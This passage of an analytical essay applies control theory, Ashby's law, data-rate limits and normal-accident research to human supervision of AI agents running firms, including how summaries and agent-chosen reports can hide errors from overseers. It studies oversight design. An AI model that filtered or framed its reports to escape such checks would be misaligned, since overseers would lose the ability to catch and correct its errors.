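Outside information relaxes the limit by at most the number of bits it carries. For example, if a coach company tells the shop every week whether a party is coming, the message carries at most one bit and can at best halve the shop's errors, averaged geometrically over all frequencies. That bound does not account for how far ahead the warning arrives. Zhao, Gupta and Cortes (2015), in *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation*, derive a similar bound for information that arrives late, and find that late information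 plays a different role from a preview.

Newer work covers nonlinear systems more directly. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) proves that a controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise if control stopped, and applies this bound to examples such as navigating microbes. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the communication a controller needs to keep its average cost below a chosen level.

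Martins and colleagues leave open how their bounds extend to more general arrangements of loops, and a firm has hundreds of loops that affect each other. Leong and Doyle's proof of the e^(pτ) limit assumes a linear loop. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) gives a related bound that, as stated, holds only for linear controllers of systems with one input and one output. Language models are not linear controllers, so the figures of 1.35 and 4.1 are best read as estimates for a simplified firm.

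Nobody appears to have calculated these limits for a real firm. The nearest case is a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, in which Dolman modelled the supply chain of Valtris Specialty Chemicals with standard industrial controllers in place of managers. Dolman used frequency plots to find where the bullwhip effect is strongest and related the controllers' settings to company policies, but the study is a simulation and deals with tuning rather than Bode's limits. For whole economies, Brock, Durlauf and Rondina (2013), in *Design limits and dynamic policy analysis*, worked out how monetary policy that reduces variation at some frequencies increases it at others. Their analysis allows for people who anticipate the policy, which partly answers Lucas's objection. Other applications are only analogies. Lipták (2010), in *Is the Economy a Controllable Process?*, describes the world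 economy as a runaway industrial process without calculating any limit.

### What a supervisor can add

Supporters of human supervision are right that every controller will sometimes make things worse, but this includes human controllers. By Stein's estimate, a person balancing a stick can respond accurately up to about two swings per second, and any other controller with that bandwidth would have the same trouble balancing short sticks. A manager who reads the same reports as the software, can take the same actions and has the same reserves becomes part of the controller, and the two together still face the limits that the software faced alone.

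Such a manager can still correct bad tuning. In the shop with the distant supplier, cutting the gain from a half to a quarter lowers the largest S from 6 to 1.8. But this is a choice between existing trade-offs, and software could make it too. Once the controller is as good as its information and equipment allow, a supervisor can improve on it only by adding a new measurement, a new action or more slack.

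A new measurement might be a bank alert that reveals a growing loss sooner. If it shortens the firm's reaction time from 14 days to three, the minimum peak falls from 4.1 to 1.35. A new action might be closing a loss-making account, which stops the growth altogether. Slack can mean a larger stock or cash reserve, so that the same swings do less harm. It can also mean a less ambitious target. In the example with bands W and 2W, a firm that only halves slow disturbances enlarges the others by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.2 if it cuts them to a tenth.

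People can often add these things. A shop manager can phone the coach company, persuade a supplier to deliver early or ask the owner for more cash. But the theorems don't distinguish between people and machines, so a second AI agent with access to the coach company's bookings would relax the limit just as much.

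## How much a regulator must know and be able to do

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, describes how many responses a regulator needs. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or responses a system has. A new action helps a supervisor only if it suits the problem. The law seems to support both sides of the argument about supervision. People may have responses that the software lacks, but a fleet of AI agents can do far more different things than one person can respond to.

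### The law of requisite variety

Suppose 64 kinds of trouble can hit the coffee shop in a week, and its software has 8 responses. The software must then use at least one response for 8 or more kinds of trouble. If the same response to different kinds of trouble always produces different results, at least 8 different results are possible, whatever rule the software follows.

Ashby's general statement is

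H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

H is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify which case occurred. The 64 troubles have 6 bits of entropy and the 8 responses have at most 3, so the outcomes must have at least 3 bits, which requires at least 8 different outcomes.

The law requires that, under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Someone who knows the response is therefore at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. Learning the response removes at most H(response) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, so at least H(disturbance) − H(response) bits remain. Someone who doesn't know the response is at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, which gives the inequality H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response).

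Businesses often don't meet this condition. If a full refund satisfies every customer, whatever went wrong, one response deals with all 64 complaints. Slack also reduces the number of responses needed, since a shop with 100 tins on the shelf doesn't need a different response for every level of weekly sales between 0 and 100. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts another term, K, for the variety that buffers absorb. If buffers absorb 2 bits in the shop's case, the minimum falls from 8 outcomes to 2.

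Having enough responses is not sufficient, because the regulator must also know which one to use. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* describes this knowledge, in the simplest case, as a rule that assigns an action to each disturbance the regulator perceives. Software that chose among its 8 responses by rolling a die would have 3 bits of variety and remove none of the variation. The sharper form of the law subtracts only the information that the responses carry about the disturbances:

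H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; response)

*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991; first published 1958) links Ashby's law to Claude Shannon's theorem in information theory that a correction channel can remove no more noise than the information it carries.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss better options. The inequality follows from definitions once its condition holds, so it is sound mathematics, but anyone applying it to a firm must still show that the condition holds there, and few do. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to another reprint of Ashby, complains that many later uses of the law have only a tenuous connection to what he wrote.

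### Does a good regulator need a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem about what a regulator must know, in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, the regulator responds to the system's state, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy.

The simplest of the best regulators is a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state of the business. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes picks one response and sometimes another, with different results. Always picking the response whose result is already more common overall would make the results more predictable, so the best regulator gets a single result in each state. If several responses lead to that result, the regulator can always use one of them without doing worse. Conant and Ashby call this fixed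 rule a model because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's.

The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it doesn't show that every good regulator is a model. The "model" can be very simple. The rule "order 40 tins when the shelf holds 60" qualifies, although it contains nothing about why people buy coffee. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

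Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem. They start with a set of acceptable situations, such as a room between 19°C and 25°C, and call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, the agent and its surroundings stay inside that set forever. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that update consistently as new sensor readings arrive. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps and needs few other assumptions, but the observer supplies the interpretation and the resulting model may be trivial. Even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs in this sense, so an owner can't use the theorem to judge whether a pricing agent understands its customers well enough to work without supervision.

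The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the mid-1970s, is stricter. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the two results. Under the principle, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a whole class of disturbances in order to cancel them perfectly. In a linear, time-invariant system, the copy is, for example, an integrator for constant disturbances or an oscillator for regular swings.

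Integral feedback is the simplest case. In the earlier example, a permanent rise in sales left the shop's stock at 80. Suppose the software now also orders a tenth of the running total of past shortfalls each week. The stock returns to 100 and the running total settles at 100, a tenth of which supplies the missing 10 tins. The total now records the new demand. Integral feedback would not cancel a swing in demand that repeats every 13 weeks. For that, the software would need a component that itself repeats every 13 weeks.

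So the principle specifies what a controller must contain only if the disturbances are of a known kind and the firm insists on perfect control. The shop didn't need perfect control, because with 80 tins on the shelf it wasn't about to run out. Extending the principle beyond linear systems takes further assumptions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), for example, assume in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that the controller can observe the whole system it controls, and no firm can observe its whole market. Nobody can build in a copy of a pattern that has never occurred, so something has to notice the new pattern and change the controller. This supports adding a supervising loop, but the principle gives no reason to prefer a person in that role to a program that searches the sales records for cycles.

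### How many bits a day?

Ashby's law limits how far a regulator can reduce variation, but says nothing about errors that grow while nobody corrects them. For those, engineers have the data-rate theorem. A controller that learns about a system through a digital channel can keep it stable only if the channel's rate R, in bits per step, satisfies

R > Σ log₂|λ|

The sum runs over the system's unstable modes, the independent patterns of error that grow without correction, and |λ| is the factor by which each mode grows per step. The result holds because an unstable mode makes the range of possible errors |λ| times as wide at every step, while each bit the controller receives can at best halve that range. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) traces the result to several research groups, who proved it for linear systems without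 noise and then found similar theorems for noisy ones.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 customer accounts, and an error in any of them grows by 10% a day. Each account needs log₂ 1.1 (about 0.1375) bits a day, so the firm needs more than about 1,375 bits a day. At 8 bits per character, that is about 172 characters of text, or about two short sentences. Accounts whose errors fade by themselves add nothing to this total.

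This is encouraging for people who hope to supervise large firms, but the theorem only guarantees that errors will not grow forever, and they can become very large near the minimum rate. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) examines channels that carry one of a fixed number of messages at every step. It proves that one bit per step is enough to stabilize a mode that grows by less than a factor of two per step. If the daily surprises are bounded, the bit only has to indicate whether the account is too high or too low. The controller keeps track of how large the error could be, assumes that the error lies in the middle of the indicated half of that range, and corrects by that amount.

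The table applies this rule to the 10,000 accounts, assuming that each account picks up at most $10 of new error a day. The weekly schedule only just works, because an error growing by 10% a day takes slightly more than seven days to double.

| Message about each account | Bits a day for 10,000 accounts | Largest error in an account, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a week | 1,429 | $3,700 |
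| 1 bit a day | 10,000 | $22 |
| 2 bits a day | 20,000 | $14 |
| The exact error, every day | No fixed limit | $10 |

In practice surprises have no firm upper bound, and one very large error would make this rule fail. Kostina and colleagues therefore use an occasional bit to report only whether the error is still within its expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and checks larger and larger ranges until it finds the error. The scheme is similar to an exception report, and it still works with a constant delay or the loss of a small fraction of messages.

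Real firms need more than the minimum. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the required rate depends on both the size of the growth factors and how uncertain they are. On a noisy link, errors from earlier messages keep growing until the receiver corrects them. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, show that the right measure there is "anytime capacity", which accounts for how quickly earlier messages become reliable. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves that the sensors must carry enough information about the unstable states, so detailed reports on stable accounts don't help meet the requirement. For nonlinear systems, the simple sum still applies to holding the system at one operating point, but keeping it within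 a region and bringing it back from any state are different problems.

The theorem also assumes that something has already measured all 10,000 accounts and chosen the best possible message, and that something will turn the message into 10,000 separate corrections. A manager could easily read 172 characters a day, but the characters would be useless without software to produce the message and turn it into corrections.

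### One person and a fleet of agents

People can add responses. If the shop's manager can do 8 useful things that the software can't, such as borrowing tins from the shop next door, the two together have 16 responses, or 4 bits, and the minimum number of outcomes falls from 8 to 4. Context can matter just as much. The till records look the same whether sales fell because of roadworks or because a rival opened across the street, but the shop should wait out the roadworks and may need to cut its prices to compete with the rival. A manager who looks out of the window can tell which it is. Designers could give the software both the extra responses and a camera, but only if they think of them beforehand. The manager's advantage lies in the cases they didn't think of, and we can't work out from Ashby's law how common those are.

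The opposing argument starts from the size of the fleet. If each of 100 agents can take 1,000 different actions, together they have 1,000¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 997 bits. A supervisor who can give 1,000 different instructions has about 10 bits. By this count, supervision looks hopeless even without the limits of human attention.

However, the law applies only to disturbances that affect the target, not to everything the agents might do. If the owner only wants to keep the bank balance above zero, freezing the account works whatever the agents were trying to buy. As with the refund, the law's condition doesn't hold because one response handles many disturbances, and the owner needs only one bit of information to know when to use it. Choosing the right price for every customer requires many different responses, since each mistake needs its own correction. A person can therefore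 enforce a few broad limits on a very large fleet, provided the warning comes in time, but can't steer each agent.

Stafford Beer's viable system model is a way for a small number of supervisors to handle more. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) summarises its five levels as operational units, coordination, present optimisation, future planning and ultimate policy. Each level handles what variety it can and passes on the rest. Information shrinks on the way up, which Beer called attenuation, and decisions multiply on the way down, which he called amplification. Every operating unit repeats the structure on a smaller scale. Beer also included an "algedonic" channel, an alarm that goes straight to the top.

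In the firm with 10,000 accounts, software might correct 9,900 of them by itself and report the other 100. Another program sorts those 100 by cause into five groups of 20. The owner then makes five decisions a day, one for each group, which a person can easily do, and the software applies each decision to the 20 accounts in that group.

Summarizing the accounts loses information, because no summary can contain more about them than the records behind it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of one step. Similarly, if the sorting program puts a fraud under "late payment", the owner's decision may be sensible for late payers but will be wrong for the fraud. Amplification then multiplies any mistake in the decision itself by 20.

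Who designs the filter therefore matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current agents report their own processing on their own terms, and that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can inspect the processing independently. Otherwise, according to the paper, supervision means keeping an accurate mental model of a large and very mixed stream of information while the agent works. A random sample of raw records, which the agents have not chosen, would give the owner of the 10,000 accounts some check on the sorting. It would catch common errors but probably miss a rare fraud.

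### Requisite variety in recent work on AI agents

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and make requisite variety one of its four requirements. They distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. A heater whose owner has set it never to run at full power may fail in a blizzard it could otherwise have handled. They use examples to argue that effective variety limits control, but this also follows from Ashby's formula, since H(response) measures the variety of the responses a regulator actually uses. A manager with 8 options who always picks one of the same two has at most 1 bit of effective variety.

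Chin and colleagues also include variety in time, meaning how often a regulator checks what it regulates. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful its heater, and a guard who passes a door every three minutes leaves an intruder most of that time to force it. Chin and colleagues don't derive a required speed, but the data-rate theorem gives one for errors that grow at a known rate.

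Two other points from Chin and colleagues are less rigorous. They say that a company that can answer one complaint may fail when 1,000 arrive at once because it lacks variety. But 1,000 identical complaints have almost no variety, so the company is short of staff, and one template letter might solve the problem. They also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, because rules that keep a subordinate's actions in line with the firm's goals usually remove some of its options. For instance, a cap of 200 tins on every order protects the shop from an excessively large order but also stops the software from stocking up for a festival. This trade-off is a plausible tendency, not a law, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that alignment sometimes requires more variety.

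Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose an "agent cybernetics". They restate Ashby's law as a theorem, without a proof or the condition about outcomes, and apply it to AI agents. They write that an agent's range of outputs and its range of internal states must both be at least as large as the variety of its environment. This is sound in one respect, because an agent can't respond differently to two situations that it can't tell apart, but the full inequality is an analogy. A shop's surroundings vary in endless ways, from the weather to the colour of customers' coats, and most of this variety makes no difference to its stock. Wang and colleagues make the more practical point that a few tools that combine well may give an agent more variety than many that don't. Ten tools used in any sequence of three allow 1,000 different actions, ten times as many as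 100 tools used one at a time.

The boldest claim comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing AI agents in large companies. They write that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". With O for the oversight system and A for the agents' behaviour, their first inequality is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the information that O and A carry about each other, which can never exceed H(O), so the inequality holds for any two variables. Even a supervisor who ignores the agents completely satisfies it, because the right-hand side is then zero. The inequality therefore can't show whether human oversight works.

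Telukunta and colleagues' second inequality requires human variety, multiplied by a gain G from tools such as automatic triage and summaries, to at least equal the agents' variety. This expresses Beer's idea in symbols, and the G required depends on how variety is measured. For the fleet of 100 agents and the supervisor with 1,000 instructions, G must be at least 100 if variety is measured in bits, but at least 10²⁹⁷ if it is the number of combinations. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy, but the three studies in their paper classify failures, tools and deployments without measuring either side of the inequality. Their warning that easier deployment adds agents faster than it adds oversight is more convincing. Doubling a fleet from 100 agents to 200 raises the number of pairs that could affect each other from 4,950 to 19,900.

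*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit can't be the only check on a fleet of agents, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Its narrower and more usable point is that a firm can regulate compliance with a law only if it measures the relevant fact, passes the measurement to a decision rule, and connects that rule to an intervention. A manager who sees every sale the agents make, but no record of what they promised the customers, can't enforce a ban on false promises.

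## How faults spread in tightly coupled systems

In a firm with many programs, one program's mistake becomes a disturbance for another. Suppose the coffee shop sells a box of 24 tins and the till records it as a single tin. The stock record is then too high, so the ordering software orders too little and the shelf runs empty. The forecasting software treats the missing sales as a fall in demand and cuts the usual order. The till's error causes these problems even though every program after it works as designed.

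### Complexity and coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* and later summarised it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. The theory rests on two properties of a system.

The first is interactive complexity, meaning that failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. It tends to be high where one component serves several functions, where many feedback loops exist and where instruments measure things indirectly. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, in which a fault in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

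The second property is tight coupling, which means that steps can't be delayed, their order is fixed, only one method works and there is little slack. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's book says that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking.

Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled, because a broken part brings down others, but it is linear, because engineers can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision. Perrow considers nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled.

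At Three Mile Island, two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal. Backup pumps started, but their water was blocked by valves that had been closed since maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. All this took 13 seconds. According to Perrow, the staff could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. Instead, the operators misread the situation and, following their training, cut back the emergency cooling water. This made things worse, and more than half of the core melted. It might all have melted without the insight of someone who arrived from outside about two hours later.

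Perrow argues that such accidents are unavoidable, starting from the fact that every part can fail. Suppose a system has 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of being faulty on a given day. On about one day in four, at least two parts are faulty at once. Designers can test each part, but there are thousands of possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Sooner or later an untested combination gets past the safeguards, and tight coupling spreads the damage before anyone understands it. Adding safeguards also adds parts, which creates more combinations. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems of this kind if they could kill hundreds of people at once.

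### Local discretion or central command

Perrow also found a dilemma in running such systems. Their complexity requires local discretion, because only the people closest to the work can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. But these systems are also tightly coupled, so they need central command, because events move quickly and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. In the coffee shop, the person who fills the shelves knows at once that the coffee has run out, but not that the forecasting software is about to cut the next order. Head office can stop the software but sees only the faulty stock record. Perrow saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

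Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" think good management can combine central control with local decision-making. They point to aircraft carriers, which have a strict chain of command but let the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that this works because the sailor can only abort a landing, not authorise one, and the conditions for aborting are simple.

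A firm could copy this arrangement by letting any employee or monitoring program halt an order but only head office restart it. Halting has to be safe, though. A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, and a firm that freezes all its payments still owes wages.

### Are such accidents really unavoidable?

The high-reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, also deny that accidents are inevitable. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with good safety records, and credited those records to training, backups, constant attention to small failures and respect for front-line expertise. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these operations aren't tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft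 far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The good records are therefore compatible with Perrow's theory, and they show that engineers can loosen the coupling in a system that would otherwise be dangerous.

A more damaging objection is that the theory is hard to test. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, point out that a long record without an accident doesn't rule out a future one, and that whether an accident counts as "normal" depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because designers keep ignoring its warning. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that its concepts are ill-defined and that it covers only a very small category of accidents. *Issues in Safety Science* finds that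 it fails to explain any real accident. Perrow himself did not count many famous disasters as normal accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima on management failures, and said complexity and coupling only made matters worse.

Perrow's chart of industries also fits the accident figures badly. Leveson and colleagues point out that it places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which ranks fairly low on the chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' complexity and coupling by a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

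One of the few statistical tests of normal accident theory supports part of it. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American oil refineries over five years and found that the resources available to a refinery were significantly related, in the statistical sense, to its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf treats scarce resources as a sign of tight coupling. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because a refinery short of money may also train its staff badly. But Wolf's explanation matters for firms of every kind, because it implies that a manager's budget can create tight coupling, as technology can.

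### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, but not that they make accidents inevitable. She and her colleagues say he considered only one way to make systems safer, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling between parts or install an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. Several of these measures reduce complexity.

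Dulac and colleagues also reject the assumption that an accident requires something to fail. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals. The software interpreted them as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Dulac and colleagues note that the legs and the software both worked correctly. A backup copy of the same software would also have shut down the engines.

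Leveson therefore proposed a new accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when the people, programs and organisations that control a system fail to keep it within its safety limits. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, uses the model to investigate an accident at a chemical plant. Its companion for preventing accidents is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

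1. Decide which losses and hazards matter. For the coffee shop, one hazard is having too little cash to pay wages.
2. Draw the control loops, including the people and outside companies in them.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. An order for 5,000 tins is unsafe if the bank account can't cover it.
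4. Work out what could lead a controller to do this, such as a false picture of the stock.

The method could have revealed the shop's forecasting problem before opening day, because an analyst who drew the loops would see that an empty shelf looks like low demand. But it can only examine loops that somebody has drawn, so a firm whose agents acquire new tools every month needs to keep redrawing them. Dulac and colleagues accept that it is usually impossible to predict every accident in a complex system, but they answer that lifeboats help whatever made the ship sink. Similarly, a spending cap limits the loss from an order that nobody foresaw.

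Perrow's theory and Leveson's reply both support supervision, but neither requires a person to watch in real time.

### The arithmetic of cascades

Perrow gives no number for how far a failure spreads. The simplest model that does is a branching process, in which each failure causes R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

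for R below 1. At R = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and in a real firm only the number of parts left to fail limits the damage. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies this model to blackouts, for which R is below 1 and the failures always die out eventually.

The actual number of failures can differ widely from the expected total. The table assumes that the number of new failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent random events.

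| R | Expected total | Chance that the first failure doesn't spread | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7.1% |
| 1.2 | No finite value | 30% | 32% |

At R = 0.9, two in five failures cause no others, but about one in 57 leads to at least 100. A firm could have only small incidents for months and still be at risk of a very large one. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), some researchers conjecture that power grids drift towards R = 1 by themselves, though the mechanism is unclear. A firm that keeps cutting its spare capacity until something breaks would also drift towards R = 1.

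A supervisor needs to stop only some failures. If R = 1.2 and the supervisor stops a share f of failures before they spread, R becomes 1.2(1 − f), which is below 1 when f exceeds one sixth. Stopping one failure in five gives R = 0.96 and an expected total of 25 failures, while stopping one in four gives R = 0.9 and an expected total of 10. The supervisor should therefore aim to stop well over one sixth of failures.

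Whether a person can stop enough failures depends on how fast the failures spread. Suppose a failure takes ten minutes to spread on average, and its chance of spreading in the next minute stays the same however much time has passed. A supervisor who reacts in t minutes catches a share e^(−t/10) of failures before they spread. To catch more than one in six, the supervisor must react within about 18 minutes, which is enough time to read an alert and telephone someone. If failures spread in one second on average, the limit is 1.8 seconds. At R = 3, the supervisor must stop more than two failures in three, and the limits are four minutes and 0.4 seconds.

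The supervisor also has to count failures across the whole firm. Suppose each pricing fault causes an average of 0.2 other pricing faults and 0.9 ordering faults, and each ordering fault causes an average of 0.2 other ordering faults and 0.9 pricing faults. A manager who counts only the faults within one department gets an R of 0.2, but R for the whole firm is 1.1. When the two kinds of fault cause different total numbers of further faults, R for the firm is the largest eigenvalue of the table of averages, which is the factor by which the number of faults eventually grows at each step.

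### Lost slack and mutual dependence

When the parts of a firm share a load, a small increase in that load can make R jump. Suppose a firm has five depots, each of which shuts down if it receives more than 100 parcels a day. If each normally receives 80, the loss of one sends 20 extra parcels to each of the others, which can just cope. If each normally receives 85, the loss of one leaves the others with more than 106 each, and all four shut down.

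*Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) analyses a random version of this process, in which the number of new failures depends on the load the failed part was carrying. In the model, a system either cannot break down completely or has a definite chance of doing so. In the depot example, the firm could also save the other four depots by turning away 25 parcels a day. Software can do this immediately if someone has authorised it to refuse customers' parcels.

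Dependence between firms can have the same effect without automation. *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* describes a fire in March 2000 at a chip factory in New Mexico that left the phone maker Ericsson short of millions of chips. Ericsson had not recognised the factory as a bottleneck, and the shortage eventually drove it from the market.

Mutual dependence between networks is even more dangerous. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009, a preprint of a result published in *Nature* in 2010) studies two networks that need each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has one partner in the other network, and works only if that partner works and the node itself stays connected to the main body of its own network. When some nodes fail, others lose their connection, their partners fail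 too, and those failures cut off still more nodes.

A randomly connected network with an average of k links per node keeps a connected core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. For two such networks that depend on each other, the surviving fraction must exceed 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can therefore lose up to 75% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

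The collapse is also sudden. A single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes fail. In the pair, the core still contains about 31% of all nodes at the threshold, and a slightly larger initial failure destroys it completely. For example, if 40% of the nodes fail at first, the equations give a working core of 53% after the first stage, then 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses slow to about 1.5 percentage points a stage, which a supervisor could easily mistake for recovery, and then speed up until nothing is left.

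Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. In a firm, a well-protected payment system might similarly depend on one obscure program that renews its password.

These thresholds don't apply to a company, which has neither random links nor exactly one partner for every part. A firm can also keep a manual fallback, which the model rules out. The useful lesson is to look for circular dependencies. If the monitoring software needs the same login service as the agents it monitors, a fault in that service disables both.

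### Systems tuned for the expected

Firms also become fragile by preparing too precisely for the shocks they expect. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrate this with a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The designer wants as many trees as possible to survive and knows where sparks are likely to fall. The best designs put many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. On average, these designs can keep trees alive on more than 90% of the grid, far more than random planting can.

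A design tuned to expected faults can do worse than an untuned one when the pattern of faults changes. Suppose a forest of 100 trees has room for one firebreak, a fire burns every tree on its side of the firebreak, and 90% of sparks fall on the same ten trees. A firebreak around those ten limits the expected loss to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 trees, compared with 50 if the firebreak splits the forest in half. If sparks start to fall evenly across the forest, the expected loss in the tuned design rises to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82 trees, while the expected loss in the evenly divided forest stays at 50.

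The tuned forest is also sensitive to mistakes in construction, since one tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. Carlson and Doyle suggest accepting a slightly lower yield for more protection. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves the model mathematically and finds that a designer who gives extra weight to large losses makes disastrous fires much rarer.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their model isn't meant to represent any particular system realistically. But like the designer in their model, an agent that sets stock levels from last year's sales keeps reserves where trouble was common and removes them where it was rare. A human manager with the same records and a profit target would probably do the same. The remedy is to change the target, for example by requiring a minimum cash reserve that the agent can't spend, even if it looked useless last year.

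### A machine-run firm on Perrow's chart

Perrow put most manufacturing in the linear, loosely coupled corner of his chart and research firms in the complex, loosely coupled corner. A machine-run firm doesn't belong in any one corner, and Leveson's criticism that the chart should classify systems by the design of each part, not by industry, applies to it. A large version of the coffee shop might have parts in every corner.

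| Part of the firm | Interactions | Coupling | Supervision that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly stock orders | Linear | Loose | Almost any, including occasional review |
| Automatic bank payments | Linear | Tight | Central limits, fixed in advance |
| Choosing new products | Complex | Loose | Discretion for whoever knows the customers |
| Repricing every minute, with advertising and orders reacting to each price | Complex | Tight | No good fit until the firm loosens a link |

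Perrow's dilemma applies to the last row. The firm can loosen the coupling in this part, for example by letting prices affect orders only once a day. Orders would then respond more slowly to changes in demand, but a bad price could not trigger thousands of orders and empty the bank account in an hour.

### What automation changes

Automation tends to tighten coupling. Software that minimises costs will cut spare stock and idle staff unless its objective assigns them some value. Automation also removes the pauses between steps. A clerk who carried an order between offices may have been slow, but had time to notice a suspicious quantity, such as 5,000 tins.

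Shared software adds a kind of complexity that Perrow called common-mode connections. If 20 shops use the same pricing model, a bad update starts 20 failures at once. With R = 0.9 in each shop, the expected total is 200 failures, compared with 10 from a single initial failure. If the safeguards run on the same model, the same weakness may disable them too.

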